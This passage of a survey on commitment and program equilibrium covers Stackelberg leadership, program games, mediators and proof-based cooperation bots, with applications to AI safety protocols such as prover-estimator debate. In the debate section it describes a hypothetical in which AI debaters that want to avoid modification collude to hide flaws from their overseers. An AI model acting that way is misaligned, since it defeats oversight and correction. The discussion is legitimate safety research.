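The efficient method for two contracts works upward from the ends of the tree. At each point it keeps two lists, one of outcomes that the first player can bring about with its own contract and one of outcomes that both players could reach together. It moves an outcome from the second list to the first if the first player can threaten the other with a worse one. At the top, the first player picks its favourite outcome from the first list. The running time grows with the number of points in the tree multiplied by the number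 of endings.

Hidden moves make even one contract hard to analyse. Hall-Andersen and Schwartzbach prove this by turning a logic circuit into a game. The player with the contract sets each variable to true or false by giving up one of two options, and the other players' incentives make them act like the circuit's gates. The player with the contract gets its higher payoff only if the circuit's output is true, so finding the best contract means finding settings that make the output true, a standard example of a problem with no known efficient solution. Each further contract adds another player's response to account for. With two contracts, the first player to commit needs settings that work whatever the second does. With three, it needs settings that leave the third player a suitable response to whatever the second does.

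These are worst-case results, and particular games may be much easier to solve. But AI systems that interact through private messages or hidden reasoning are playing games with hidden moves, so an analyst cannot assume the efficient methods will work.

### Equilibria that survive commitment

An analyst who doesn't know which players can commit could look for predictions that don't depend on it. Rosenthal (1991) proposed a test for this purpose in *A note on robustness of equilibria with respect to commitment opportunities*. An equilibrium is commitment-robust if neither player would gain by committing first.

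The equilibrium of Conitzer's game is not robust, because the row player gets 1 in it and could get at least 2 by leading. In the matching game of van Damme and Hurkens, the equilibrium that gives both players 2 is robust, but the one that gives both 1 is not. In zero-sum games every equilibrium is robust, because neither player gains by leading.

Rosenthal recognised that both players might have opportunities to commit, so he treated his test as a necessary condition that an equilibrium should meet. Van Damme and Hurkens question whether the test is even necessary, because the worse equilibrium of their matching game fails it but survives when the players choose when to commit.

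The answer also depends on what kind of commitment players can make. In Dutta and Ishii's *Coordinating by Not Committing* (2013), players narrow down their own options over several rounds before acting, and the number of rounds depends on what they do. Although both players move at the same time in each round, the outcome is unique and efficient in pure coordination games and in the stag hunt, where two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together but each could safely catch a hare alone. So the ability to commit can remove a bad equilibrium or leave it in place, and knowing that two AI systems can commit is not enough to predict which will happen.

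### Who leads in AI safety proposals

UK AISI wants to know how robust safety proposals are to different equilibrium concepts. This matters, for example, in a prover-verifier game, where one AI system, the prover, tries to convince a less capable checker, the verifier, that its answers are correct. Suppose 60 out of 100 claims are true and only true claims have proofs. The prover wants the verifier to accept as many claims as possible, and the verifier wants to accept the true ones and reject the false ones.

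If the verifier leads, it can commit to reject every claim that comes without a proof. The prover's best reply is to prove the 60 true claims, and the verifier judges all 100 correctly. If the prover leads, it can commit never to give proofs. The verifier then does best by accepting everything, which makes it right only 60 times. The designer therefore wants the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier leads. The verifier's commitment also has to hold, because a verifier facing a prover that never gives proofs would rather accept its claims.

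In analyses of debate, the untrusted system can be the leader. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the prover leads and its opponent, the estimator, follows. The goal is to prevent a dishonest debater from hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. For example, a debater might argue that a very large number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that no range contains an actual factor. Its opponent can run a quick test showing that the number is not prime, but may be unable to find the range that contains a factor.

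In the prover-estimator protocol, the prover breaks its claim into smaller ones and the estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a smaller claim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. This continues until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. If there are 100 smaller claims and neither side can tell which one is false, the estimator can give each a 99 per cent probability of being true. The prover is unlikely to find an estimate that is far off, so it gains little from a hidden flaw.

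The proof determines the order of commitment. An honest prover can secure a positive payoff against any estimator, so it can safely go first. The estimator's strategy comes from repeatedly playing the prover against itself, so the prover must already be fixed. "Leading" here means that the prover stays fixed while the estimator adapts to it. Neither system has to make a binding promise to the other.

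Being right is then the prover's best commitment. How much it can earn depends on the depth of the argument, *d*, and on a stability number, *ρ*. This number limits how much more likely the main conclusion is to change than any of the smaller claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an honest prover can expect at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on almost all questions, provided that it can answer all the smaller questions and its argument is stable. A prover that is right 80 per cent of the time can expect at most four-fifths of that amount, plus a small error term, against a well-chosen estimator. In every equilibrium close enough to the exact one, the prover is therefore right on nearly all questions. (The July 2026 version corrects the definition of stability, because a mistake in the original had caused an error in the main theorem.)

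For the guarantee to be useful, training has to bring both systems very close to their best possible payoffs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a claim about what most studies of a drug show, when two-thirds of them find that it works, and calculate a stability number of 4. With an argument of depth 5, the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is then 1/4,096. To guarantee that the prover is right more than 95 per cent of the time, both systems would have to be within about 0.0000024 of their best possible payoffs, in a game where the last round alone can be worth up to 1. The theorem shows that the incentive favours honesty, but an incentive this small might not affect training.

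Debate is also a zero-sum game, which limits what the prover could gain from leading. The two systems have nothing to bargain over, since any deal that raised one system's score would lower the other's by the same amount. But this holds only if they care about nothing except their scores. UK AISI asks how debate would change if an AI knew it was in training and wanted to avoid modification. If both debaters wanted to avoid modification, each might gain from hiding a flaw. The game would then no longer be zero-sum, and both could benefit from a binding agreement.

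## Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

A leader in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains nothing by committing to an action, because the follower defects whatever that action is. The leader could gain by committing to a rule of cooperating if the other player cooperates and otherwise defecting. This is a conditional commitment, in which a player's action depends on what the other player has committed to. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the idea to a 1956 essay by Schelling, who wrote that a player making a threat must commit to a conditional choice. The outcome is clear if one player adopts a rule and the other then picks an action, but there may be no outcome if both adopt rules.

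### Rules that refer to each other

Suppose two shops each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that if the shops kept adjusting their prices to try to satisfy both, the adjustments would never end.

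Commitments that depend on the other player's action can fail to determine a single outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with their commitments. If one player commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no outcome is consistent with both commitments.

Nigel Howard tried to avoid such circles in 1971 by arranging rules in levels. At the lowest level, a player picks an action. One level up, it picks a rule for responding to the opponent's actions, and above that, a rule for responding to the opponent's rules. Each rule refers only to the level below it, so the outcome is always definite. But there are infinitely many levels, and *A commitment folk theorem* suggests that this complexity is why Howard's model found few applications.

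The paper replaces the levels with a single restriction. Each player chooses a device to act for it, and a device may respond to the other player's device but not to the action that device produces. A shop's advertisement must therefore determine a price for every advertisement the competitor could place. It can do this by combining a posted price with a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both shops post $500 and subtract $50 from the other's posted price, both sell at $450. The prices are definite, although neither shop undercuts the other's selling price.

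A device space consists of the devices available to each player and a response function, which gives the action each device takes against each opposing device. In the commitment game, the players choose devices simultaneously, the devices act, and the players receive the payoffs of the base game. The device space is voluntary if players can also decline to commit. This requires a neutral device for every action in the base game, which takes that action against any opposing device. Each opposing device must also respond identically to all neutral devices. Without the requirement that commitment be voluntary, a device space could guarantee cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma by containing only devices that cooperate.

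The paper illustrates the definitions with a divorce. Each spouse can be cooperative or aggressive, with the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs used so far, the commitment game looks like this:

| | Flexible lawyer | Tough lawyer | No lawyer, cooperative | No lawyer, aggressive |
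|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flexible lawyer** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Tough lawyer** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **No lawyer, cooperative** | 0, 5 | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **No lawyer, aggressive** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any other choice, and is strictly better if the other spouse hires one too. Two flexible lawyers are therefore an equilibrium, in which each spouse gets 3. Two tough lawyers are also an equilibrium, since neither spouse could get more than 1 by switching alone. A spouse with a flexible lawyer gets 5 against a cooperative spouse without a lawyer, because the rules on voluntary devices don't let the lawyer distinguish between cooperative and aggressive spouses who have no lawyer.

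Conditional commitments can also harm people outside the game. *A commitment folk theorem* cites earlier results on price-matching promises, which can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice. If two shops post $500 and promise to match any lower posted price, a shop that cuts its price to $450 takes no customers from the other and earns $50 less on each sale.

### Programs that compare their texts

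Software offers a concrete way to build such devices. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* starts from John von Neumann's idea that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before it selects an action or a mixture of actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that no player could raise its expected payoff by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

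For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Tennenholtz uses a program that compares the two submitted texts. If they are identical, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. When both players submit this program, the texts match and both players get 3. A player that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by switching. (The comparison is fragile, because a single extra space counts as a difference.)

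The programs avoid the shops' problem because they compare two files, which always finishes, instead of predicting each other's actions. Tennenholtz also forbids loops, so every valid program reaches an action, and he assigns a very low payoff to any player that submits a faulty program.

He then proves a folk theorem, which is a result that every feasible, individually rational payoff can arise in some equilibrium. Each player has a floor, the lowest expected payoff to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can. Take any target, meaning a strategy for each player, that leaves nobody below their floor. All players submit the same text. It contains the target strategies and, for each player, the strategies with which the others could hold that player to its floor. The program runs as follows:

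1. It looks up which player it is acting for, so that identical texts can produce different actions.
2. It compares its own text with each of the other programs. If one of them differs, it plays its part in holding that program's owner to the floor.
3. If all the texts match, it plays its part in the target.

A player that deviates alone gets at most its floor, and the target already gave it at least that much, so no player gains by deviating. With two players, no equilibrium can give a player less than its floor, because that player could submit a program that ignores the other program and plays whatever mixture secures the floor.

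The theorem allows a wide range of outcomes in the threat game. The Threatener can hold the Target to 2 by planning to carry out the threat, and the Target can hold the Threatener to 0 by refusing. Suppose the intended strategies are for the Target to give in half the time and for the Threatener to drop the threat after a refusal. The Target then expects 3 and the Threatener expects 1. If the Threatener submits a different program, the Target's program refuses, and the Threatener gets at most 0. If the Target submits a different program, the Threatener's program carries out the threat after any refusal, so the Target gets at most 2. Neither side gains by switching programs, so this partial extortion is a program equilibrium. Full extortion and no extortion are also program equilibria, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one of the three over the others.

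### Randomising separately or together

Tennenholtz's theorem covers targets in which the players randomise independently. *A commitment folk theorem* covers correlated targets as well, in which one random draw settles both players' actions. The paper uses a game called fight-or-relinquish to show the difference:

| | Other fights | Other relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

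Fighting is better whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium gives each player 2, which is also each player's floor. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual restraint doesn't help, because nobody gets the prize of 10 unless one player takes it.

Suppose both players fight with probability *p*, independently of each other. Each expects 2*p*² from the times when both fight and 10*p*(1 − *p*) from the times when it fights alone, for a total of 10*p* − 8*p*². This total peaks at 3.125, when *p* is 5/8. Different probabilities for the two players would give them unequal payoffs, so 3.125 is the most that independent mixing can give to both equally. The players still waste many opportunities, because both fight 39 per cent of the time and both relinquish 14 per cent of the time.

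If a fair coin decides who fights and who relinquishes, each player has an expected payoff of 5. But a player told to relinquish would get 2 by fighting and 0 by obeying, so it would fight. The game's only correlated equilibrium therefore gives each player 2. To do better with the coin, the players need a commitment that makes the loser of the toss give way.

The players can produce the coin toss themselves. In the paper's proof, a device has three parts: a description of the lottery the player wants, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part of the sum, and use the remainder to settle the lottery. Suppose one player submits 0.7 and the other 0.6, so the sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3. If the lottery assigns the fight to the row player for remainders below 0.5, the row player fights and the column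 player relinquishes.

Neither player can rig this lottery, because every remainder is equally likely as long as one of them draws its number uniformly at random from the whole range, whatever number the other picks. A player that asks for a different lottery gets at most 2 instead of 5, because the other player falls back to fighting. The scheme only works if no device can choose its number after reading the other's, and the response function ensures this.

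Fallback actions can need similar protection. In one variant in the paper, each player can fight in either of two styles. When both fight, a "copier" gets 3 if the styles match and 1 if they differ, and a "trend setter" gets the reverse. To hold the trend setter to its floor of 2, the copier must choose its fallback style at random. If the trend setter's device could read that choice, it would use the other style and get 3. The paper's device space therefore prevents devices from reacting to the opponent's fallback action.

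The gap between 3.125 and 5 does not show that programs are weaker than devices, because Tennenholtz assumes that each player settles on a single program, while *A commitment folk theorem* lets players choose their devices at random. Fortnow (2008) notes in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* that the same technique gives a similar result for Tennenholtz's model once players may choose programs at random.

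Fortnow's own model drops the ban on loops, so players may submit any program. Each step of computation shrinks the payoff slightly, and a player whose program never stops gets nothing. When one of his programs faces an unfamiliar program, it runs that program to find the opponent's action, then takes the action that is worst for the opponent. This punishment can be harsher than Tennenholtz's. In the game with two styles, the copier would know the trend setter's choice in advance and could hold the trend setter to 1 instead of 2. The lowest possible equilibrium payoff therefore depends on what the punishing player knows about the opponent's action.

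### If players can override their programs

Players in a program game submit their programs simultaneously, so subgame perfection rules out no Nash equilibria. A program equilibrium can rely on a punishment that a player would strongly prefer not to carry out, because the program executes it and the player never faces that decision.

If players could override their programs at the last moment, backward induction would predict the same outcome in the Prisoner's Dilemma as without programs. Every pair of programs would be followed by a subgame with the same payoffs as the original game. Both players would defect in that subgame, even if both programs were about to cooperate.

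The part of the plan that fails depends on the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punishment is believable, since a player is happy to defect, but the promise to cooperate is not. In the threat game, the Threatener would override the program that carries out its threat. In fight-or-relinquish, the winner of the lottery is glad to fight, and only the loser needs binding. A penalty for overriding would keep each plan in place if it were large enough:

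| Plan | Who would override | Outcome with free overrides | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Both players | 1, 1 | 2 |
| The Target gives in to the threat | The Threatener, after a refusal | 4, 0 | 1 |
| A lottery decides who fights | The loser of the lottery | 2, 2 | 2 |

A player is indifferent at these penalties, so a slightly higher penalty is enough. The penalties therefore roughly measure how strong a commitment each equilibrium needs.

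Economists who want to study agreement without commitment leave out program games because these games rely on commitment. *Implementation without commitment in moral hazard environments* (2013) classifies reading another player's code before acting as a form of commitment, because it binds that other player from choosing an action until performing it. Tennenholtz says that the computer running the programs need not have the authority to execute the actions they select. Something else must then ensure that a player whose program selects "cooperate" really cooperates.

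Matching texts therefore don't guarantee that the robot's finger will obey its program. Exchanging the texts may also be hard. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitment requires agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

### Letting a mediator act

Players can avoid reading each other's programs by giving a third party, called a mediator, the right to act for them. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2009) study mediators in *Strong mediated equilibrium*. A mediator cannot force players to use it, and those that decline act for themselves.

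*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) defines a mediator as a set of messages that each player may send and a plan for every group of players that might sign up. Each plan can be random and can coordinate the group's actions. A mediator is minimal if the only message a player can send is an agreement to sign up. A mediated equilibrium is a strategy for the mediator that makes it a Nash equilibrium for every player to sign up. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that a minimal mediator can produce any mediated equilibrium.

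Players can use the mediator without proving anything about their own code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the mediator can cooperate for both players if both sign up, and defect for a player that signs up alone. Signing up then has the same payoffs as hiring a flexible lawyer: 3 if the other player also signs up, 5 if the other cooperates on its own, and 1 if the other defects. In fight-or-relinquish, the mediator can toss a coin if both players sign up, which gives each an expected payoff of 5, and fight for a player that signs up alone.

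Ivanov and colleagues also report Monderer and Tennenholtz's result that symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs, always have a mediated equilibrium with the highest possible total payoff. To achieve this, the mediator can assign roles at random, so that everyone expects an equal share. Every finite symmetric game also has a Nash equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy and get the same payoff. That payoff is at least each player's floor and at most the equal share, so a player who declines mediation and faces the mediator's punishment cannot gain.

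Without symmetry, the outcome with the highest total payoff may leave one player below its floor, and that player will not commit. Ivanov and colleagues encountered this problem when they used reinforcement learning, in which software agents learn by trial and error from rewards, to train a mediator alongside agents in versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma and in a public good game. When the mediator was trained only to maximise total reward, agents sometimes refused to commit, either because its objective conflicted with theirs or because they could exploit the agents that had committed. Adding constraints that protected the agents' incentives dealt with the problem. The mediator also had more power when each commitment lasted for more steps of the game.

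Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in groups that deviate together. An equilibrium is strong if no group of players can change their strategies so that every member gains. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not strong, because both players gain by switching to cooperation together. The equilibrium in which both players sign up with the mediator is strong, because no joint change would raise both payoffs above 3.

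A mediator passes the override test, which a program may fail, because a player that has signed up has handed over its choice of action and cannot pretend to commit and then defect. The commitment then depends on the mediator following its announced plan. The mediator must also take the actions itself, because each player would ignore a mere recommendation to cooperate.

Mediators can have more powers than these. Those in *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) can respond to the actions of players that have not signed up. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) adds payments between the players, which they must fund without outside money. It also raises the concern that the announced punishments supporting such plans may not be credible, because a player that withdraws without knowing the others' payoffs cannot predict how they will behave afterwards.

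Players who trust nobody may try to replace the mediator with a cryptographic protocol, a fixed exchange of coded messages that does the same job. *Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* examines this for correlated equilibria and argues that natural versions of subgame perfection for players with limited computing power are too strong for such protocols. It proposes a weaker concept, threat-free Nash equilibrium, that still excludes empty threats. Its objection to subgame perfection rests on limits on computation, unlike UK AISI's objection, so it would apply even to AI systems that could not commit to anything.

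### When players have private information

So far, all the players have known one another's payoffs. In a Bayesian game, a player may know something the others don't, such as its own strength. This information is the player's type.

Conditional commitments can carry such information. *A commitment folk theorem* gives the example of a treasure that is equally likely to be in any of three places. Two players cannot talk, and they must both go to the right place to dig it up. Each lives at one of the places and knows whether the treasure is there. Without commitment devices, they can succeed at best two times out of three, which they achieve if each stays at home when the treasure is there and otherwise goes to the other's home.

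Each player now has two devices. The stubborn device stays at the player's home. The flexible device goes to the other player's home if it faces a stubborn device, and to the third place if it faces a flexible one. If each player chooses the stubborn device exactly when the treasure is at their own home, they always meet where the treasure is, because each player's choice of device reveals what that player knows.

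The players in this example want the same thing, so neither has a reason to mislead the other. Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, covers the general case, in which players make conditional commitments after learning their types. She shows that the equilibrium payoffs are exactly those that are feasible, interim individually rational (each type of each player expects at least its floor, given what it knows), and incentive compatible (no type would gain by pretending to be another).

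Conditional commitment and indefinite repetition may no longer support the same payoffs when players have private information. *Folk theorems for Bayesian (public good) games* finds that, in a class of such games that includes public good games, conditional commitment can support every payoff that repetition can, as well as some that repetition cannot.

The incentive compatibility condition can make peace impossible. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries on the verge of war over a territory. Suppose, with numbers added here for illustration, that the territory is worth 1 and war costs each country 0.1. Country B wins with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Only B knows which it is, and Country A thinks B is strong with probability 0.25. A strong B then expects 0.7 from war and a weak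 B expects 0.2, while A expects 0.1 against a strong B and 0.6 against a weak one.

A proposes a division of the territory, and B can accept it or fight. If A offers 0.7 of it, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 0.3. If A offers 0.2, a weak B accepts and a strong B fights, so A averages 0.625. A therefore offers 0.2, and B fights whenever it is strong.

Commitments of the kind Forges studies would not guarantee peace here. A peaceful settlement would have to give B the same expected share whether it was strong or weak, since a weak B would otherwise claim to be strong. A strong B would need at least 0.7, so B would have to get that much in either case, leaving A with at most 0.3. A would refuse, because it would average 0.475 by always fighting.

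B could let inspectors verify its strength, but in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example they would also discover which of two places contains B's weak point. A would gain from a sneak attack on the weak point but lose more from attacking the wrong place, so it won't launch one if it has to guess. If a strong B let the inspectors in, A would offer it 0.7, no more than B expects from war, and then attack the weak point. A strong B therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the countries fight.

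DiGiovanni and Clifton address this with a device that controls disclosure as well as action. B's device could admit the inspectors only if A's device bound A not to attack and to concede 0.8 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one. There would then be no war. A would average 0.65 instead of 0.625, a strong B would get 0.8 instead of 0.7, and a weak B would get 0.2 as before. This settlement is not incentive compatible, because a weak B would gain by passing as strong, but it still works because the inspectors would discover B's true strength.

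DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such devices, every feasible and interim individually rational payoff can arise in equilibrium, so Forges's third condition is not needed. If every player submits a device from an agreed set, the devices disclose their owners' types to one another and carry out the target. If one player submits a different device, the others still share their types among themselves, but they hide them from the deviator and hold the deviator to its floor. They hide their types because the floor is defined for a deviator who is still uncertain about them, and a better-informed deviator might get more. The devices that Peters and Szentes proposed in 2012 disclose types unconditionally, which leaves a punishing player open to exploitation.

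If an AI system shows its source code, the other side may be able to read private information from it before disclosing anything itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for an agent's strategy in a separate module from its private information. Alternatively, each agent could place a copy of itself in a sealed environment, where the copies inspect each other in full and report back only what their commitment devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the environment would delete its contents. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton judged that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and the ability to commit that their theorem requires.

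## Programs that respond to behaviour rather than to text

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so one extra space in either program's text makes both defect, and each designer gets a payoff of 1 instead of 3. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two agents of this kind would also defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python.

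Even if the program ignored spaces, other differences in the text would still mislead it. It would need to recognise every program that behaves as it does, and no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) calls the exact-copy equilibrium fragile and unlikely to come about in practice. Theorists have therefore designed programs that respond to what the opponent's program does. Some of these programs search for a mathematical proof of how the opponent's program will act, and others run it to find out.

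### Cooperating on proof

The proof-based approach took shape at an April 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which produced *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study programs with a limited proof search. Their main example is DUPOC, short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation", which later work calls DupocBot. It checks whether any text of up to *k* characters is a valid proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, where *k* is its proof budget. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise.

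The proofs use the standard axioms of arithmetic or an extension of them. Arithmetic can describe any computer program, so the two players can write their programs in different languages.

If the proof system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects. Its owner therefore never gets 0, and an opponent can get at most 3, by cooperating in a way that DupocBot can verify. If two DupocBots cooperate with each other, then neither owner can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

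Both programs cooperate as long as *k* is large enough, though this is not obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it looks as though each proof would have to contain another, and so on until the search ran out of room. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks what the programs would do. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95 per cent guessed that both would defect.

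The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if a proof system can prove the statement "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. The system can therefore prove such a statement only when it can already prove P, which is surprising because one might expect a sound system to be able to prove it for any P.

Now let P be the statement that the two DupocBots cooperate. If there is a proof of P within their budgets, both programs find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone can establish this much by reading the code, and Löb's theorem supplies the rest. Leaving aside the limit on length, the argument goes like this:

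1. Construct a sentence, L, which states: "If there is a proof of L, then the two programs cooperate." Logicians have a standard technique for building sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose there is a proof of L. Checking that proof gives a further proof, of the fact that L has a proof. Combining this fact with L yields a proof that the programs cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that the programs cooperate, both find it and cooperate.
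4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if there is a proof of L, the programs cooperate. That is exactly what L states, so this reasoning proves L.
5. Since L now has a proof, step 4 implies that the programs cooperate.

These five steps can be written as a finite proof, and the two programs find this proof. The only fact it uses about the programs is that they cooperate when they find a proof of cooperation, so it doesn't have to trace one program's reasoning about the other's reasoning.

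The programs in the 2014 paper had unlimited time and memory, so nobody could have run them. Critch's version of Löb's theorem, published in a journal in 2019, takes the length of proofs into account. Suppose the system can prove, for every sufficiently large *k*, that a proof of P with at most *k* characters would make P true. Then, for every *k* above some threshold, P has a proof of at most *k* characters. The proof fits within this limit because a single general argument covers all large values of *k*, and applying it to a particular value adds little more than the digits of *k*. Raising *k* from a million to a billion makes the number only three digits longer but allows the proof 999 million more characters.

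The theorem gives no value for the threshold. Trying every text in alphabetical order is also too slow to be practical, since the time needed grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem does not depend on the search order. If both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. The researchers conjecture that two DupocBots with a more efficient search could run on an ordinary computer, but leave this as an open problem.

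A program can also cooperate without proving that its opponent is certain to cooperate. In one variant, a program cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. Two such programs both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1, which is 0.9 when *q* is 0.95.

### Friendly rules that lead to defection

CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule and cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. If it can search only proofs of up to ten characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of that defection is so short. It finds a proof and defects when the limit is a billion characters.

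Unlike DupocBot, CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates, so its owner never gets 5 at the other player's expense. But two CupodBots with large budgets defect against each other. The proof is the same as the proof that two DupocBots cooperate, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". A proof that the CupodBots defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and their budgets are large enough to find it.

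Critch and colleagues draw a lesson for human institutions. Two organisations may be cooperating only because neither understands the other well enough to be sure it will defect. If they then become transparent to each other, defection may become a self-fulfilling prophecy. An organisation that expects to become transparent should therefore first adopt a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other side will.

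The program CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove the conditional "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision seems to depend on the other's. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot, although the two programs look for proofs of different statements.

DIMCID is meant to protect its owner from exploitation by defecting if it can prove the conditional "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues asked, as an easy exercise, what happens when DIMCID plays a program that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that this answer is wrong. In logic, a conditional counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. A proof of DIMCID's conditional would make DIMCID defect, which would make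 the "if" part false and the conditional true, whatever the opponent did. Because a proof would make the conditional true in this way, DIMCID finds one if its budget is large enough, and so defects against every program. CIMCIC avoids this problem because a proof of its conditional makes it cooperate. The "if" part is then true, so the opponent must cooperate too.

These mistakes matter for program equilibrium as a solution concept because it assumes that designers know what their programs will do. Critch and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to model designers as being in equilibrium if they cannot predict the outcome of a single game between two programs whose code they can read. Their own mistake about DIMCID, a program only a few lines long, supports this argument.

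### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured, but could not prove, that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, which would give DupocBot's owner 5 and CupodBot's owner 0. This would follow if the two programs were perfect mirror images, because they would then take opposite actions, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. But the symmetry is imperfect, because exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" in their code leaves the proof checker unchanged, and statements about cooperation might have shorter proofs than statements about defection.

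Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by specifying a proof system in which the exchange works perfectly. The system adds to ordinary arithmetic two symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which is which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols.

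DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it, and CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects against it. Swapping cooperation and defection turns each program into the other, so it also exchanges the two statements. If both programs have the same budget, their searches either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, CupodBot would defect even though DupocBot had proved that it cooperates. A sound proof system cannot prove a false statement, so both searches fail. DupocBot then defects and CupodBot cooperates, as Critch and colleagues had conjectured.

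This holds at every budget, whereas the results that depend on Löb's theorem need a large one. CupodBot does cooperate and DupocBot does defect, so both programs were searching for proofs of true statements, but neither statement has a proof short enough to find. The result applies to the proof system that Duclaux and colleagues built. Critch and colleagues did not specify their system, and the tempting argument would still have its gap in a system that treats the two actions differently.

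The table gives the payoffs when programs with the same large budget meet, with the row program's owner first:

| | DupocBot | CupodBot | CIMCIC | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **CupodBot** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 | Open | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **CIMCIC** | 3, 3 | Open | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **DIMCID** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

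The open case depends on whether one program can prove, within its budget, that another program's search has failed. A search can fail even when no short proof shows that it failed. For example, suppose a program cooperates if it finds a proof that it defects against its own copy, and otherwise defects. It can never find this proof, because finding it would make the program cooperate, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So the program defects, but there is no proof of this within its budget.

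Duclaux and colleagues trace all their open cases to a single unsolved problem in logic, which is roughly whether a system can prove in about *n* symbols that it has no contradictions of up to *n* symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematics in which a small core program verifies every step of a proof. Of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs, they settled 69 and reduced the other nine to the unsolved problem. Language models wrote most of the project's roughly 159,000 lines of code, which does not affect the validity of the proofs because Lean checks them all. A reader still has to trust an existing library of formal logic and confirm that ten basic definitions mean what they should. About 96,000 of the lines concern how many symbols a proof system needs to verify its own proofs. Critch and colleagues had assumed that this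 number grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a much looser limit, which is enough for Löb's theorem.

### Cooperating on simulation

Proofs are of little use against a program that nobody can analyse, such as a large neural network. Oesterheld's alternative is a program that only has to run its opponent. It cooperates immediately with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's simulated move.

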